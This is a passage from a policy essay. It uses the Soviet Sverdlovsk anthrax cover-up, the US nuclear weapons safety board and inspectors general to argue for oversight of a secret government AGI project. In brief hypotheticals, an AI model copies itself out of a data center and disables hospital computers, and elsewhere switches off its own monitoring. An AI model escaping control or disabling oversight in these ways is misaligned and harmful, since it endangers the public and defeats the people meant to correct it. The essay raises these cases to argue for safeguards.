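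In April 1988 Soviet physicians presented their case in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, at meetings that Meselson had arranged. Einsel (1988) reported on the first meeting to the CIA's deputy director in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*. The physicians described 17 skin cases and 79 intestinal cases, and said that 64 of the intestinal patients had died. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and he told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. He also kept asking to investigate in Sverdlovsk, as he had since 1986. The Federation of American Scientists, which published Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, urged both countries to open their biological defense sites to each other's scientists.

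Meselson was an independent expert, but he was wrong about the cause of the outbreak for most of a decade, largely because the Soviet state decided which evidence he could see. An outside reviewer who depends on a project for data can end up lending credibility to its cover story.

### Yeltsin's admission and the map of the victims

Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, told President George Bush in February 1992, as president of Russia, that the American accusations were true. In May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". He also said that at the time of the outbreak he had gone to the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, who had phoned the defense minister and ordered him to scrap the facilities. The military had moved the laboratories to another region instead. Yeltsin may have told the story to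 excuse his long silence. But if it is true, the most powerful official in the region could not stop the work even with the support of the head of the KGB. It continued at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, in a plant that could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

Yeltsin's government let Meselson's team visit in June 1992 and again in August 1993. The KGB had taken the medical records, so the researchers identified the victims mainly from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families. They compared the list with gravestones and with pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies, and they interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, as well as nine survivors or their relatives. They found 77 cases, 66 of them fatal.

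The researchers then worked out where each person had been during the day in the week of April 2. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the patients, and they placed 60 of them in a strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Some of the others had jobs that could have taken them into the strip, such as driving a truck.

Investigators dated the leak using five patients who were army reservists. The five lived and worked outside the strip, but had attended classes at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19, that began on the morning of April 2. Archived readings from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day. For the rest of April, it came from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of readings. Sheep and cattle also died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometers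 away, with the earliest confirmed deaths on April 5.

A Russian official had objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have made many more people ill near the compound than farther away. The researchers answered with a standard model of how a plume spreads. Between 0.3 and 3 kilometers from the source, the dose along the middle of the cloud falls by a factor of 40. But the cloud also widens and reaches more people, so the total dose across its width falls only by a factor of four. The results also explained the late deaths without contaminated meat, since people fell ill up to six weeks after that one day's exposure.

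Russian pathologists had already shown from preserved tissue that the victims had inhaled the spores (Meselson 1993, *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*). When the mapping study came out in *Science* in November 1994, Meselson called it "definitive proof" (The Moscow Times, *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*). The study has gaps. Nobody under 24 appears among the cases, and the researchers could not say why. But the reservists, the wind and the animals independently point to the same place on the same day.

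American intelligence had been right about the source, although the CIA had wrongly believed that Soviet troops handled almost all of the emergency response. The size of the leak remained in dispute. Meselson's team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount small enough that the institute might have been doing only the defensive research that the treaty allows. American weapons specialists thought that pounds must have escaped, and one recalled that he and his colleagues "hooted" at Meselson's figure.

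Russia has since largely withdrawn the admission. In 1998 a Russian general told an interviewer that his own computer analysis had pointed to sabotage as the cause of the outbreak. Under Vladimir Putin, officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet program was purely defensive.

### Defectors and a treaty without inspectors

A Biopreparat scientist who worried about safety in the 1980s had no legitimate place to report his concerns. His managers were breaking the treaty themselves, and the health ministry had helped spread the false story that tainted meat caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Telling a prosecutor or newspaper editor would have been a serious crime, because the program was a state secret. An internal safety office could have helped prevent a missing filter, but it could not have reported that the plant was illegal, because its superiors had ordered the plant.

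Defectors revealed the truth about the program. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Kelly says Western governments already had extensive intelligence, but only Pasechnik's account was credible enough to get their leaders' attention. Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, later defected to the United States. He had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and knew far more than Pasechnik about the organization as a whole.

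Defection is a poor way for a society to learn about danger. Pasechnik defected ten years after the Sverdlovsk leak, and he told a foreign intelligence service, not the people living near the plants. President Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher then raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev. Hoffman (2010), who published internal Kremlin documents, reports that Soviet leaders privately debated the cover-up while rebuffing the Western protests.

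The treaty was no more help, because it has no inspectors and no procedure for checking whether a member complies. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, as Russia does now. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added verification. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the United States objected that the checks would not catch cheaters, would let cheaters claim to be in compliance, and would expose the secrets of companies and biodefense laboratories. Rissanen (2002) reports that by September 2002 the United States opposed even holding follow-up meetings before the next treaty conference in 2006. The members set up a working group in 2022 that may discuss verification, but Dando and Whitby (2024) thought rapid progress unlikely.

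### Why the visits failed

The treaty had no inspection procedure, so the three governments had to improvise one. Gorbachev invited British and American experts to Biopreparat, and they visited four institutes in January 1991. Kelly, who took part in every visit, writes that the negotiations beforehand took so long that the Soviet side had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials closed the plague laboratories under a false quarantine. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the visitors were told that milling machines built to contain dangerous material were for grinding salt.

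In September 1992 Russia signed the Trilateral Agreement, a joint statement with Britain and the United States, and promised access to any non-military biological site at any time. That November Russia held an official inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. British and American observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched, and the inquiry concluded that nothing improper was happening there. In October 1993 and January 1994 the British and American teams returned to Obolensk and visited three new sites, where they found hardened production buildings, aerosol test chambers and space for lines to fill weapons. But they could visit only four sites, some of which shared a location with other suspicious organizations. Because the Russians defined a site by its legal boundary, the teams had to give up another visit to see the building next door.

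The Russians insisted on visiting Western sites in return. They had seen four in the United States in December 1991 and claimed to have found a mothballed weapons capability there. In 1994 they visited the drug company Pfizer, which agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the industry's anger over this helped lead the United States to reject the draft agreement in 2001. After the Pfizer visit, the talks stalled over access to military sites, which Russia never allowed, and the process ended in April 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister that Washington did not answer.

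The Western governments lost interest too, since they had other business with Russia that was more likely to succeed. Kelly still counts the visits as a partial success because they confirmed what Pasechnik had said. But Biopreparat was only the edge of the program, and the visitors never saw the military institutes at its center.

### How far the comparison with a secret AI project holds

Unlike Biopreparat, a secret American AGI project could be lawful. No treaty forbids one, and Congress could fund it in a classified budget. Its engineers could lawfully report a danger to certain officials, though those channels have their own weaknesses. That could change if governments agreed to limit the training of very capable models and one government secretly broke the agreement. Its engineers would then be in the same position as Biopreparat's scientists.

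A lawful project could still have a cover story. Suppose the government says that a guarded data center runs climate simulations, but it actually trains an AGI system. A model then copies itself out and disables the computers of several hospitals, and officials blame foreign hackers to protect the cover story. The hospitals' technicians look for the hackers' tools and restore machines that the model can still reach, while project engineers who know how to find the copies are not allowed to tell them. The doctors in Sverdlovsk who disinfected kitchens were misled in much the same way.

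Denying that a project exists also defeats each of the four tests. An inspector cannot ask for access to a compartment she has never heard of. An engineer cannot describe a fault to an outsider without revealing that the project exists, so even a routine safety report becomes a leak. Managers could punish the engineer for the leak without discussing the fault. If someone ordered the work to stop, managers could move and rename it, as the Soviet military apparently did after 1979.

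A nationalized AGI project therefore needs a law that makes its existence public, names its director and forbids the government from running a second project under another name. Its methods, model weights and location could stay secret. Officials should be free to refuse to explain an accident in public, but giving a false cause should be a crime, and the people treating victims or repairing systems should be told the true cause within hours. Inspectors should have authority wherever the project's work is done, including at contractors' sites, or managers could hide an experiment by moving it to a contractor. Inspectors should also be able to question technical staff without their managers present, because at Koltsovo the technicians told the truth until their superiors contradicted them.

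Security officials would object that an acknowledged project invites spies and sabotage, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give them some reason to worry. But a secret project might not stay hidden for long, because it would use thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and well-known researchers would suddenly disappear from public life. Rival intelligence services would probably notice before the American public did. The Soviet Union hid its program from most of the world for years, but Zilinskas points out that weapons other countries didn't know about couldn't deter them. An acknowledged project can deter rivals while keeping its methods secret.

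## The American nuclear weapons complex and its safety board

The United States has run a secret program on the scale of a nationalized AGI project before. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. It cost about $2 billion and employed some 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. Its plants grew into the complex that still produces American nuclear weapons. Officials in the complex hid some harms for much longer than the Soviet government hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In 1988 Congress created an outside safety board for the complex, which is the closest American precedent for a safety overseer inside a secret AGI project.

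### The Manhattan Project and Senator Truman

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called compartmentalization of knowledge "the very heart of security". It could have caused a disaster at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project separated uranium for the bomb. According to the physicist Richard Feynman's account years later, the Army had told the plant how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction in water. The danger came to light because Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, happened to see workers moving tanks of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they said they would. Los Alamos then sent Feynman to explain the danger.

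Congress knew very little about the Manhattan Project. Senator Harry Truman chaired a committee that investigated waste in war production, and in 1943 it began asking about Hanford, a huge plant near Pasco, Washington, that would make plutonium. On June 17 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, telephoned Truman and told him the plant was part of a very important secret development. Truman answered, "You won't have to say another word to me," and dropped the inquiry. He tried again in March 1944, and Stimson turned him down. Truman became Vice President in January 1945 but knew almost nothing about the project until he became President that April.

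In 1944 Stimson briefed three House leaders and four senators because the project needed more money. They got the funds through inside the Army's budget without telling their colleagues what the money was for, and they did not oversee the project. After the war Congress set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with a legal right to full information, but its members mostly pressed for more weapons.

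### What the weapons plants hid

On the night of December 2, 1949, operators at Hanford dissolved uranium fuel that had cooled for only sixteen days instead of the usual three months or so, and deliberately let the radioactive iodine escape. The Air Force wanted to practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air and needed a similar plume to measure. The "Green Run", named after the fresh or "green" fuel, released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131, compared with about 20 from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid, and children take it in mainly through milk, but nobody warned the farms and towns downwind. Residents found out in 1986, when journalists and local campaigners pressed the Energy Department into releasing thousands of pages of Hanford's records. The records also covered routine releases, which came to roughly 700,000 curies, most of it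 by the end of 1947.

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the weapons program injected plutonium into eighteen hospital patients to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed in 1994, found evidence of consent for only one of them. In its 1995 report the committee estimated that the government had sponsored several thousand radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974, though most used tiny doses that probably did no physical harm.

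The committee also brought to light a memo of April 17, 1947 by Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the weapons plants. Haywood told staff to classify documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The memo stayed secret until 1994. A congressional report had described the plutonium injections in 1986, but few people noticed until Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the Albuquerque Tribune, identified some of the patients in 1993. Haywood's order would break today's rule against classifying information to avoid embarrassment. But the patients and families with grounds to sue could not see the documents, and people in their position today still couldn't.

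Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of bombs. In September 1957 a fire burned through the filters of one building and released plutonium, but residents did not learn that plutonium had spread beyond the fence until 1970, when independent scientists sampled the soil. The Energy Department long claimed that hazardous-waste law did not apply to its weapons plants, but a federal court rejected the claim in 1984. On June 6, 1989, more than seventy agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, getting in on the pretext of a meeting about a threat from environmental extremists. The contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. The grand jury wanted to charge individuals, but prosecutors charged none. A judge sealed the grand jury's report and later released only an edited version.

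The raid was possible because the FBI did not answer to the Energy Department and because the site was subject to an ordinary law. A statute creating an AGI project could easily exempt it from such laws to speed up the work, which would leave outside investigators with no crime to pursue.

### Why the plants regulated themselves

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear energy and regulated it. In 1974 Congress split the commission and gave regulation of civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The weapons plants went to the agency that became the Energy Department in 1977. The department wrote the plants' safety rules, hired contractors to run them and judged whether it was following its own rules.

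The NRC passes the fourth test because it has the power to stop the work. A reactor cannot run without an NRC license, and the NRC can order a plant to close. In March 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room, and the plant stayed closed for two years.

Secrecy doesn't rule out a regulator of this kind, but it can keep the public from learning what the regulator knows. The NRC also licenses the private factories that make fuel for the Navy's reactors, where much of the work is classified. In March 2006, about 35 liters of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at one of them, in Erwin, Tennessee, and could have started a chain reaction. The NRC knew about the leak and used its authority to deal with the company, but it kept the leak from the public, including the town, for more than a year under a policy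 that protected information about Navy fuel.

The Chernobyl accident helped turn Congress's attention back to the weapons plants. Hanford's N Reactor, like Chernobyl's RBMK, used graphite and water and had no full containment building. The Energy Department shut it down in January 1987 for safety improvements and never restarted it. AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a profile of the agency, also credits press reports of contamination and safety violations with pushing Congress to investigate. On September 30, 1988, the day after the law creating the safety board took effect, a congressional hearing made public a contractor's memo listing thirty serious incidents at the Savannah River reactors in South Carolina, some of which had been kept secret for up to 31 years.

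### How the board works

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has five members. Under the U.S. Code, the President appoints them from among civilian nuclear safety experts, and the Senate must confirm them. No more than three may come from one party, and none may work for the Energy Department or have significant financial ties to it or its contractors. Members serve five-year terms. They and their technical staff hold security clearances, and the law entitles them to "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, personnel and information they consider necessary. According to DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023), the Board may also station inspectors at the plants, issue subpoenas, and set binding reporting requirements for the energy secretary, including for classified information.

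But the Board cannot order the department to fix anything. The law describes the energy secretary as the "operator and regulator" of the weapons plants, and the Board's mission is to advise him. The Board reviews the design of every new plant but may not delay construction. Its functions exclude the safety of the weapons themselves, though it may see information about weapons when its work requires it. An AGI board with the same limits could review the safety of the data center's fire doors and power supply, but not the safety of the model.

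The Board's main tool is the formal recommendation. Under the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations*, the Board first sends a draft to the secretary, who has 30 days to comment. The Board then votes on a final version and publishes it, and the secretary must publicly accept or reject it, normally within 45 days. If he accepts, the department must write a plan to carry it out. If he refuses, the Board can reaffirm its recommendation. He must then decide again and explain his decision to Congress, but he can refuse a second time. A recommendation about an imminent or severe danger also goes to the President.

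### What happened to Recommendation 2020-1

In 2020 the Energy Department was rewriting its main nuclear safety regulation. Its proposed changes included dropping the system that ranked its nuclear facilities by hazard. The Board objected that the changes "would actually erode the regulatory framework" and issued Recommendation 2020-1 on March 13, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor (2020). The energy secretary, Dan Brouillette, asked on April 27 for 45 more days to respond, and the Board agreed the next day. The department published its revised regulation that October.

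The department eventually wrote a plan to carry out the recommendation. But in a July 2026 letter to Congress, DNFSB (2026) reported that steps promised in the plan were overdue and that the department had met none of its commitments on open recommendations in the past six months. By then the department was revising its safety rules again, and it had not shown the Board many of the drafts, including proposed changes to the rule that limits workers' radiation exposure. Undark's *The Nuclear Safety Protections in Federal Crosshairs* (2026) describes the department as stripping away radiation protections since May 2025, when President Trump signed four orders to revive the nuclear industry. The department told reporters it was still evaluating what to change.

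A recommendation that the department rejected fared about the same as this accepted one. In Recommendation 2019-2, the Board asked for better protection for workers near the Savannah River plant that handles tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads, because an earthquake and fire there could expose them to large doses of radiation. In 2023 the Board used its binding power to require yearly reports on safety improvements at the plant. The report due in April 2026 had not arrived by July.

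The system used to work better. According to AllGov's profile, which is out of date on this point, the department never formally rejected a recommendation, and the Board's letter describes full cooperation for most of the past three decades. Secretaries in those years seem to have thought that a public refusal would have consequences for them.

### The fight over access

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which let officials withhold information from the Board and added legal hurdles for its staff. ProPublica's *Nuclear safety board slams energy department plan to weaken oversight* (2018) reported that Board members from both parties argued at a hearing that August that the order violated the Atomic Energy Act. Insurance Journal (2018) adds that Board staff had already struggled to get information about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and safety problems at its plutonium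 facility. The department denied that it was changing its approach to safety and refused to suspend the order.

Congress sided with the Board in 2019. It replaced the law's phrase "ready access" with the present "prompt and unfettered access" and specified that access did not depend on how hazardous the department considered a facility. The department refused no requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022, according to Exchange Monitor, and the two agencies signed a memorandum on cooperation in February 2022. The new law may have helped, but the administration had also changed.

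In 2026 the department again began refusing the Board's requests. Between January and June it explicitly denied the Board eight kinds of access, several of them under a memo that its senior leaders issued on March 10. The Board called its access problems the most significant in its history. It lost its place on a regular safety call among the weapons sites. Reports from Nevada arrived with sections blacked out, and the Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped sending its weekly highlights. The Board could not review the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives at the Pantex plant in Texas. It asked the secretary for a plan to restore access by May 30, and he did not reply, although such reporting requirements are legally binding.

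Department officials justified the eight refusals by calling the information internal, "pre-decisional" or outside the Board's responsibilities. They did not cite classification for any of them, and the Board's staff already had clearances. An AGI overseer with every necessary clearance could be refused in the same way, so a law that guarantees clearances should also name the meetings, databases and draft documents that the overseer is entitled to access, and let no one in the project decide what is relevant.

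The Board can issue subpoenas, but a court would have to enforce them, and judges tend to avoid disputes between two parts of the executive branch. Its other recourse is publicity. The law requires it to tell Congress every six months what the department has refused, and it publishes those letters. In November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) covered the summer's letter for readers in Nevada, where some of the withheld reports and schedules concern a nuclear site.

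### A board with one member

The Board needs three members for a quorum and has one. In October 2023 it announced that it had lost its quorum, and it did so again after its former chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025 and left two members. Thomas Summers, the acting chair, left when his term ended on October 18, 2025. He could not stay on because a 2019 amendment lets members serve past the end of their terms only to prevent the loss of a quorum, which the Board had already lost. The remaining member is Patricia Lee, whose term runs to October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

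Congress had tried to provide for the loss of a quorum by letting the chair issue recommendations for one more year if another member agrees. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, warned that after that year the Board could offer "only nonbinding advice", as quoted in The Spokesman-Review. On a plain reading of the law, however, Lee lost the power to make recommendations as soon as Summers left, because there was no second member to agree with her. Before leaving, Summers gave senior staff authority to issue reporting requirements. President Trump had nominated nobody when Summers left, although Summers understood that officials were vetting two candidates. The law requires the President to nominate someone within 180 days or send the Senate an explanation, but it sets no penalty. In July 2026 Lee signed the letter to Congress alone.

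The staff have kept working. On October 28, 2025, ten days after Summers left, highly radioactive material caught fire inside a sealed safety box at Savannah River while workers were extracting a rare form of plutonium. They had only done the procedure with far smaller quantities before. The Board published a one-page report that December, and La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab* gives its findings. The extinguisher failed to put out the fire, which burned for 45 minutes, and the gas it released slightly injured one worker. Some first responders could not get through security because their badges lacked the right designation. A secret data center would need to make sure in advance that emergency crews can get in. The Board's report came out about six weeks after the fire, while the people around Sverdlovsk waited thirteen years for an honest account of the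 leak there.

### The President's power to remove members

No one had to be fired to bring the Board to this point, but the President could probably have dismissed its members too, because the Board's law does not limit his reasons for removing them. The NRC's law allows removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", yet Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 after Hanson had spoken up for the agency's independence. No President had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear*. At a meeting in Idaho that summer, Seth Cohen, who later became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy, told officials, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." The White House now reviews all the commission's draft rules, according to E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*. In May 2026 a commissioner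 told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in sixteen months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026).

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not limit the President's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed such limits. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it for him. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's distinct history. The Court did not rule on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*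 (2026) considers similar protections at other agencies legally precarious.

This makes it hard to design an AGI overseer that passes both the third and fourth tests. The Court treated the power to issue binding rules, decide cases and sue as executive. A board that could halt a training run would almost certainly count as executive too, so the President could remove its members. In a national project, he would also be in charge of the work they were trying to halt. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board with this kind of binding authority. The Court did not define the limits of executive power, so a purely advisory board might keep some protection from removal, but it could not halt a training run. An overseer that belonged to Congress, as the Government Accountability Office does, would be safe from removal by the President. However,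 the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so that overseer could investigate and publish but not order a halt.

The Congressional Research Service suggests procedural rules instead, such as requiring a certain number of members before an agency can act. At the DNFSB, a quorum rule undermined independence, because a President could weaken the Board just by leaving seats empty. For a nationalized AGI project, Congress could forbid spending on any training run above a set size until a quorum of its safety board had approved it. Empty seats would then hold up the project, giving the President a reason to fill them. He could still nominate people who would approve everything, so the Senate would have to be willing to reject them.

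### Where the board is stronger and weaker than the Soviet regulator

The American board does far better than the Soviet regulator did at reporting outside the chain of command. It publishes its recommendations, investigations and complaints, and it writes directly to Congress. Shteynberg's commission did not give its account until the Soviet state was already falling apart.

The Board also has a stronger claim to see secret work, because it has a legal right of access and its staff have clearances. That advantage has shrunk in practice, since in 2026 American officials refused to give the Board reports that it had received for years, much as the Soviet institutes had refused Shteynberg. He could still use the court's copies, while the Board's only recourse so far has been to write to Congress.

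Board members who displease the authorities risk at most their jobs, whereas the Soviet regulator's inspector at Chernobyl went to a labor camp. But the Board itself is easy to weaken, while the Soviet regulator grew stronger after the disaster.

The Board has less power to stop work than the Soviet regulator had, at least on paper. The Soviet regulator had to approve the RBMK's design, so in theory it could have rejected it. The Board has no such veto, and in 2024 it could only warn the energy secretary about geological faults that run through an underground laboratory in Nevada, where scientists test plutonium with high explosives. The government had known of the faults since at least 1989 but had not determined whether they could still move. According to Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* (2026), the Board's staff think that past earthquakes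 may have shifted the rock by 17 feet or more. One of the Board's engineers fears that a tremor could topple equipment onto an explosive package and set it off. The Energy Department replied in December 2024 that it was planning to study the faults. In April 2026 the Board reported that the department had still taken no substantive action, and the laboratory was preparing to expand and run its experiments more often.

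## Inspectors general in the defense and intelligence agencies

The safety board watches the nuclear weapons plants from outside the Energy Department. Inside the department, as in almost every large federal agency, an inspector general audits the agency, investigates wrongdoing, and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Congress created this system with the Inspector General Act of 1978, after fraud scandals in several agencies. An AGI project inside an existing department would have an inspector general from its first day, without any new law. But in the departments most likely to run such a project, the department head can keep the inspector general away from secret work.

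### The ordinary powers

Under the general rules in the U.S. Code, the President appoints inspectors general and the Senate confirms them. The agency head supervises the inspector general but may not prevent an audit, investigation or subpoena. Inspectors general have a right to every record available to their agency unless a law specifically mentions the inspector general and limits that access. Congress added this access rule in 2016, after the FBI had withheld grand jury and wiretap material from the Justice Department's inspector general for years.

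Inspectors general can subpoena only people and companies outside the federal government, so their access to an AGI project would depend heavily on its legal form. If a company trained the model under contract, the inspector general could subpoena its training logs, and a federal court could enforce the subpoena. The Defense Department's inspector general could also compel the company's engineers to testify. If government employees trained the same model in a federal laboratory, the inspector general could only request the logs. If the agency unreasonably refused, the inspector general could report the refusal to the head of the agency, who may have ordered it.

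Inspectors general can recommend changes but cannot order them. The agency's head has six months to decide how to respond to an audit recommendation and another six months or so to carry out the decision. If the agency misses the deadline, the inspector general lists the matter in reports that go to Congress twice a year. This may be quick enough for a badly run contract, but an AGI laboratory could finish a training run before anyone had to respond to a recommendation about that run. The Inspector General Act also does not authorize inspectors general to publish information that other laws protect.

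### Who can block an inquiry into secret work

The CIA was the last major agency to get an inspector general of this kind. Until 1989, the director chose the agency's inspector general. Investigators of the Iran-Contra affair, a secret scheme to sell arms to Iran and fund rebels in Nicaragua, had found that office too weak. Kaiser (1989) told Congress in *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General* that the new inspector general had more autonomy than the old one but less than those in other agencies. Under the U.S. Code today, the main difference is that the CIA director may stop any inquiry or subpoena to protect "vital national security interests". The director must then explain the decision to the two congressional intelligence committees.

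The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* gives the defense secretary control over any inspector general inquiry that needs information about intelligence, sensitive operational plans, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The methods and weights of a military AGI project would almost certainly qualify. The Treasury secretary has a similar power, according to the U.S. Code (2021), so the exception extends beyond the defense and intelligence agencies.

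The 2016 law that strengthened inspectors general elsewhere also gave the energy secretary a new power to withhold information from the Department of Energy's inspector general. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy*, the secretary may deny the inspector general access to intelligence and to Restricted Data, a category of nuclear information that is "born secret", or classified from the moment it is created. AI research does not normally fall into that category. If Congress made AI research born secret by extending the category to cover it, the secretary could also deny the inspector general access to that research.

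The intelligence agencies as a group also have an inspector general, whose office Congress created in 2010. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, supervises this official and may stop an inquiry on the same ground as the CIA director. If Clayton's Super Intelligence Force ever took charge of an AGI project, he could therefore stop an investigation of his own work.

| Office | Who can intervene | What they can block | When Congress finds out |
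|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Secretary of Defense | Inquiries, subpoenas and access to secret material | From the inspector general within 30 days, then the secretary's reasons up to 30 days later |
| CIA | Director of the CIA | Inquiries and subpoenas | From the director, with reasons, within 7 days |
| Intelligence Community | Director of National Intelligence | Inquiries | From the director, with reasons, within 7 days |
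| Energy Department | Secretary of Energy | Access to Restricted Data and intelligence | From the inspector general, within 30 days of the secretary's notice |

Suppose the defense inspector general opens an inquiry in March into a model that has switched off its own monitoring, and the secretary orders the inquiry stopped. The congressional committees might not receive the secretary's reasons until May, and their members would probably have to keep those reasons secret. Still, a formal order leaves a record and invites questions, so most secretaries would probably avoid issuing one if they could.

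Officials can more easily avoid an inspector general's scrutiny by not disclosing that a program exists. The National Security Agency's inspector general did not learn of the agency's warrantless surveillance program until about ten months after it began. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* has the best rule on access, under which classification or a compartment is not "in and of itself" a sufficient reason to withhold material. But the rule helps only an inspector general who already knows what to ask for. Officials can also give other reasons for withholding material, as the Energy Department did when it called the safety board's requests "pre-decisional".

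### The CIA's review of its own interrogation program

The best-documented inspector general inquiry into a secret program is the CIA's 2004 review of how it detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. The inspector general, John Helgerson, learned of the program in November 2002, when James Pavitt, who headed the CIA's clandestine service, told Helgerson's office that the agency was interrogating prisoners at secret sites abroad. By then interrogators had waterboarded one of them, Abu Zubaydah, dozens of times. That same month another prisoner, Gul Rahman, died in a secret prison in Afghanistan, probably of cold, after guards had left him half-naked and chained to a concrete floor. In January 2003 Pavitt asked the office to investigate reports that officers had used unauthorized methods on a third prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Some employees had also told the office that they feared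 the work at one site violated human rights.

Helgerson's staff interviewed more than a hundred people and collected over 38,000 pages of documents. They also watched the videotapes of Abu Zubaydah's interrogation at the site that held them and compared the tapes with the written logs. They counted 83 applications of water to his face in August 2002. Several tapes were blank or broken, and the staff found a 21-hour gap that included two waterboarding sessions.

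The Justice Department had approved waterboarding based on a written description. The review found that interrogators used far more water, far more often, than the description suggested. In March 2003 they waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had planned the September 11 attacks, 183 times. The CIA's medical office said that nobody had consulted it when the agency first weighed the risks, and that it had no reason to think waterboarding at this intensity was effective or medically safe. An AGI project could go wrong in the same way if its leaders approved a dangerous experiment based on a written safety case and the engineers then ran a different experiment.

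The review also described unapproved methods. An officer had held a handgun near al-Nashiri's head and had revved a power drill while al-Nashiri stood naked and hooded. Helgerson's staff found that the prisoners had provided intelligence that helped the CIA identify and capture other terrorists, but could not determine whether the harsh methods had produced anything that ordinary questioning would have missed. The staff also found no evidence that the plots the prisoners described had been imminent.

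Helgerson finished the review on May 7, 2004. It was top secret, and few people outside the CIA could read it besides senior officials, government lawyers and the leaders of the intelligence committees. The CIA first told the other members of the Senate committee about the interrogation methods in September 2006, on the day President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged the program. After the American Civil Liberties Union sued for the review, the government released a few legible passages in 2008 and a much fuller version in August 2009, more than five years after Helgerson finished it. The CIA did not release further passages until 2016.

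The review helped lead the CIA's director, George Tenet, to suspend the harsh methods within weeks while government lawyers reconsidered them. Public anger over photographs of abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq probably also contributed to his decision. The CIA resumed most of the methods later that summer and used them until 2007, although it never waterboarded anyone again. In November 2005 the head of the clandestine service, Jose Rodriguez, ordered staff to destroy the videotapes. The notes Helgerson's staff had taken became one of the main records of what the tapes had shown.

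In 2007 CIA Director Michael Hayden had a lawyer on his staff, Robert Deitz, examine the office of the agency's inspector general, John Helgerson. CIA officers had complained that the office's investigations were slow and unfair. Some of these complaints may have been justified, and people under investigation need protection from a careless inspector. Members of Congress nevertheless objected that the director was investigating the official whose job was to investigate the agency. Only the President could dismiss Helgerson, who stayed until he retired in 2009. But in early 2008 Hayden told employees that Helgerson had agreed to changes, including an ombudsman to hear complaints about his office. An inspector general for an AGI project would also attract complaints, and a body outside the project should handle them.

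The CIA did well compared with Biopreparat, where nobody could lawfully investigate anything. Helgerson gained access to the program, told Congress what he found and kept his job. But he depended on Pavitt to tell him that the program existed, and his report came more than a year after the last waterboarding. Although a late report can still help prevent further abuse, it would be much less useful after an AI system had copied itself out of a laboratory.

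### The dismissals of January 2025

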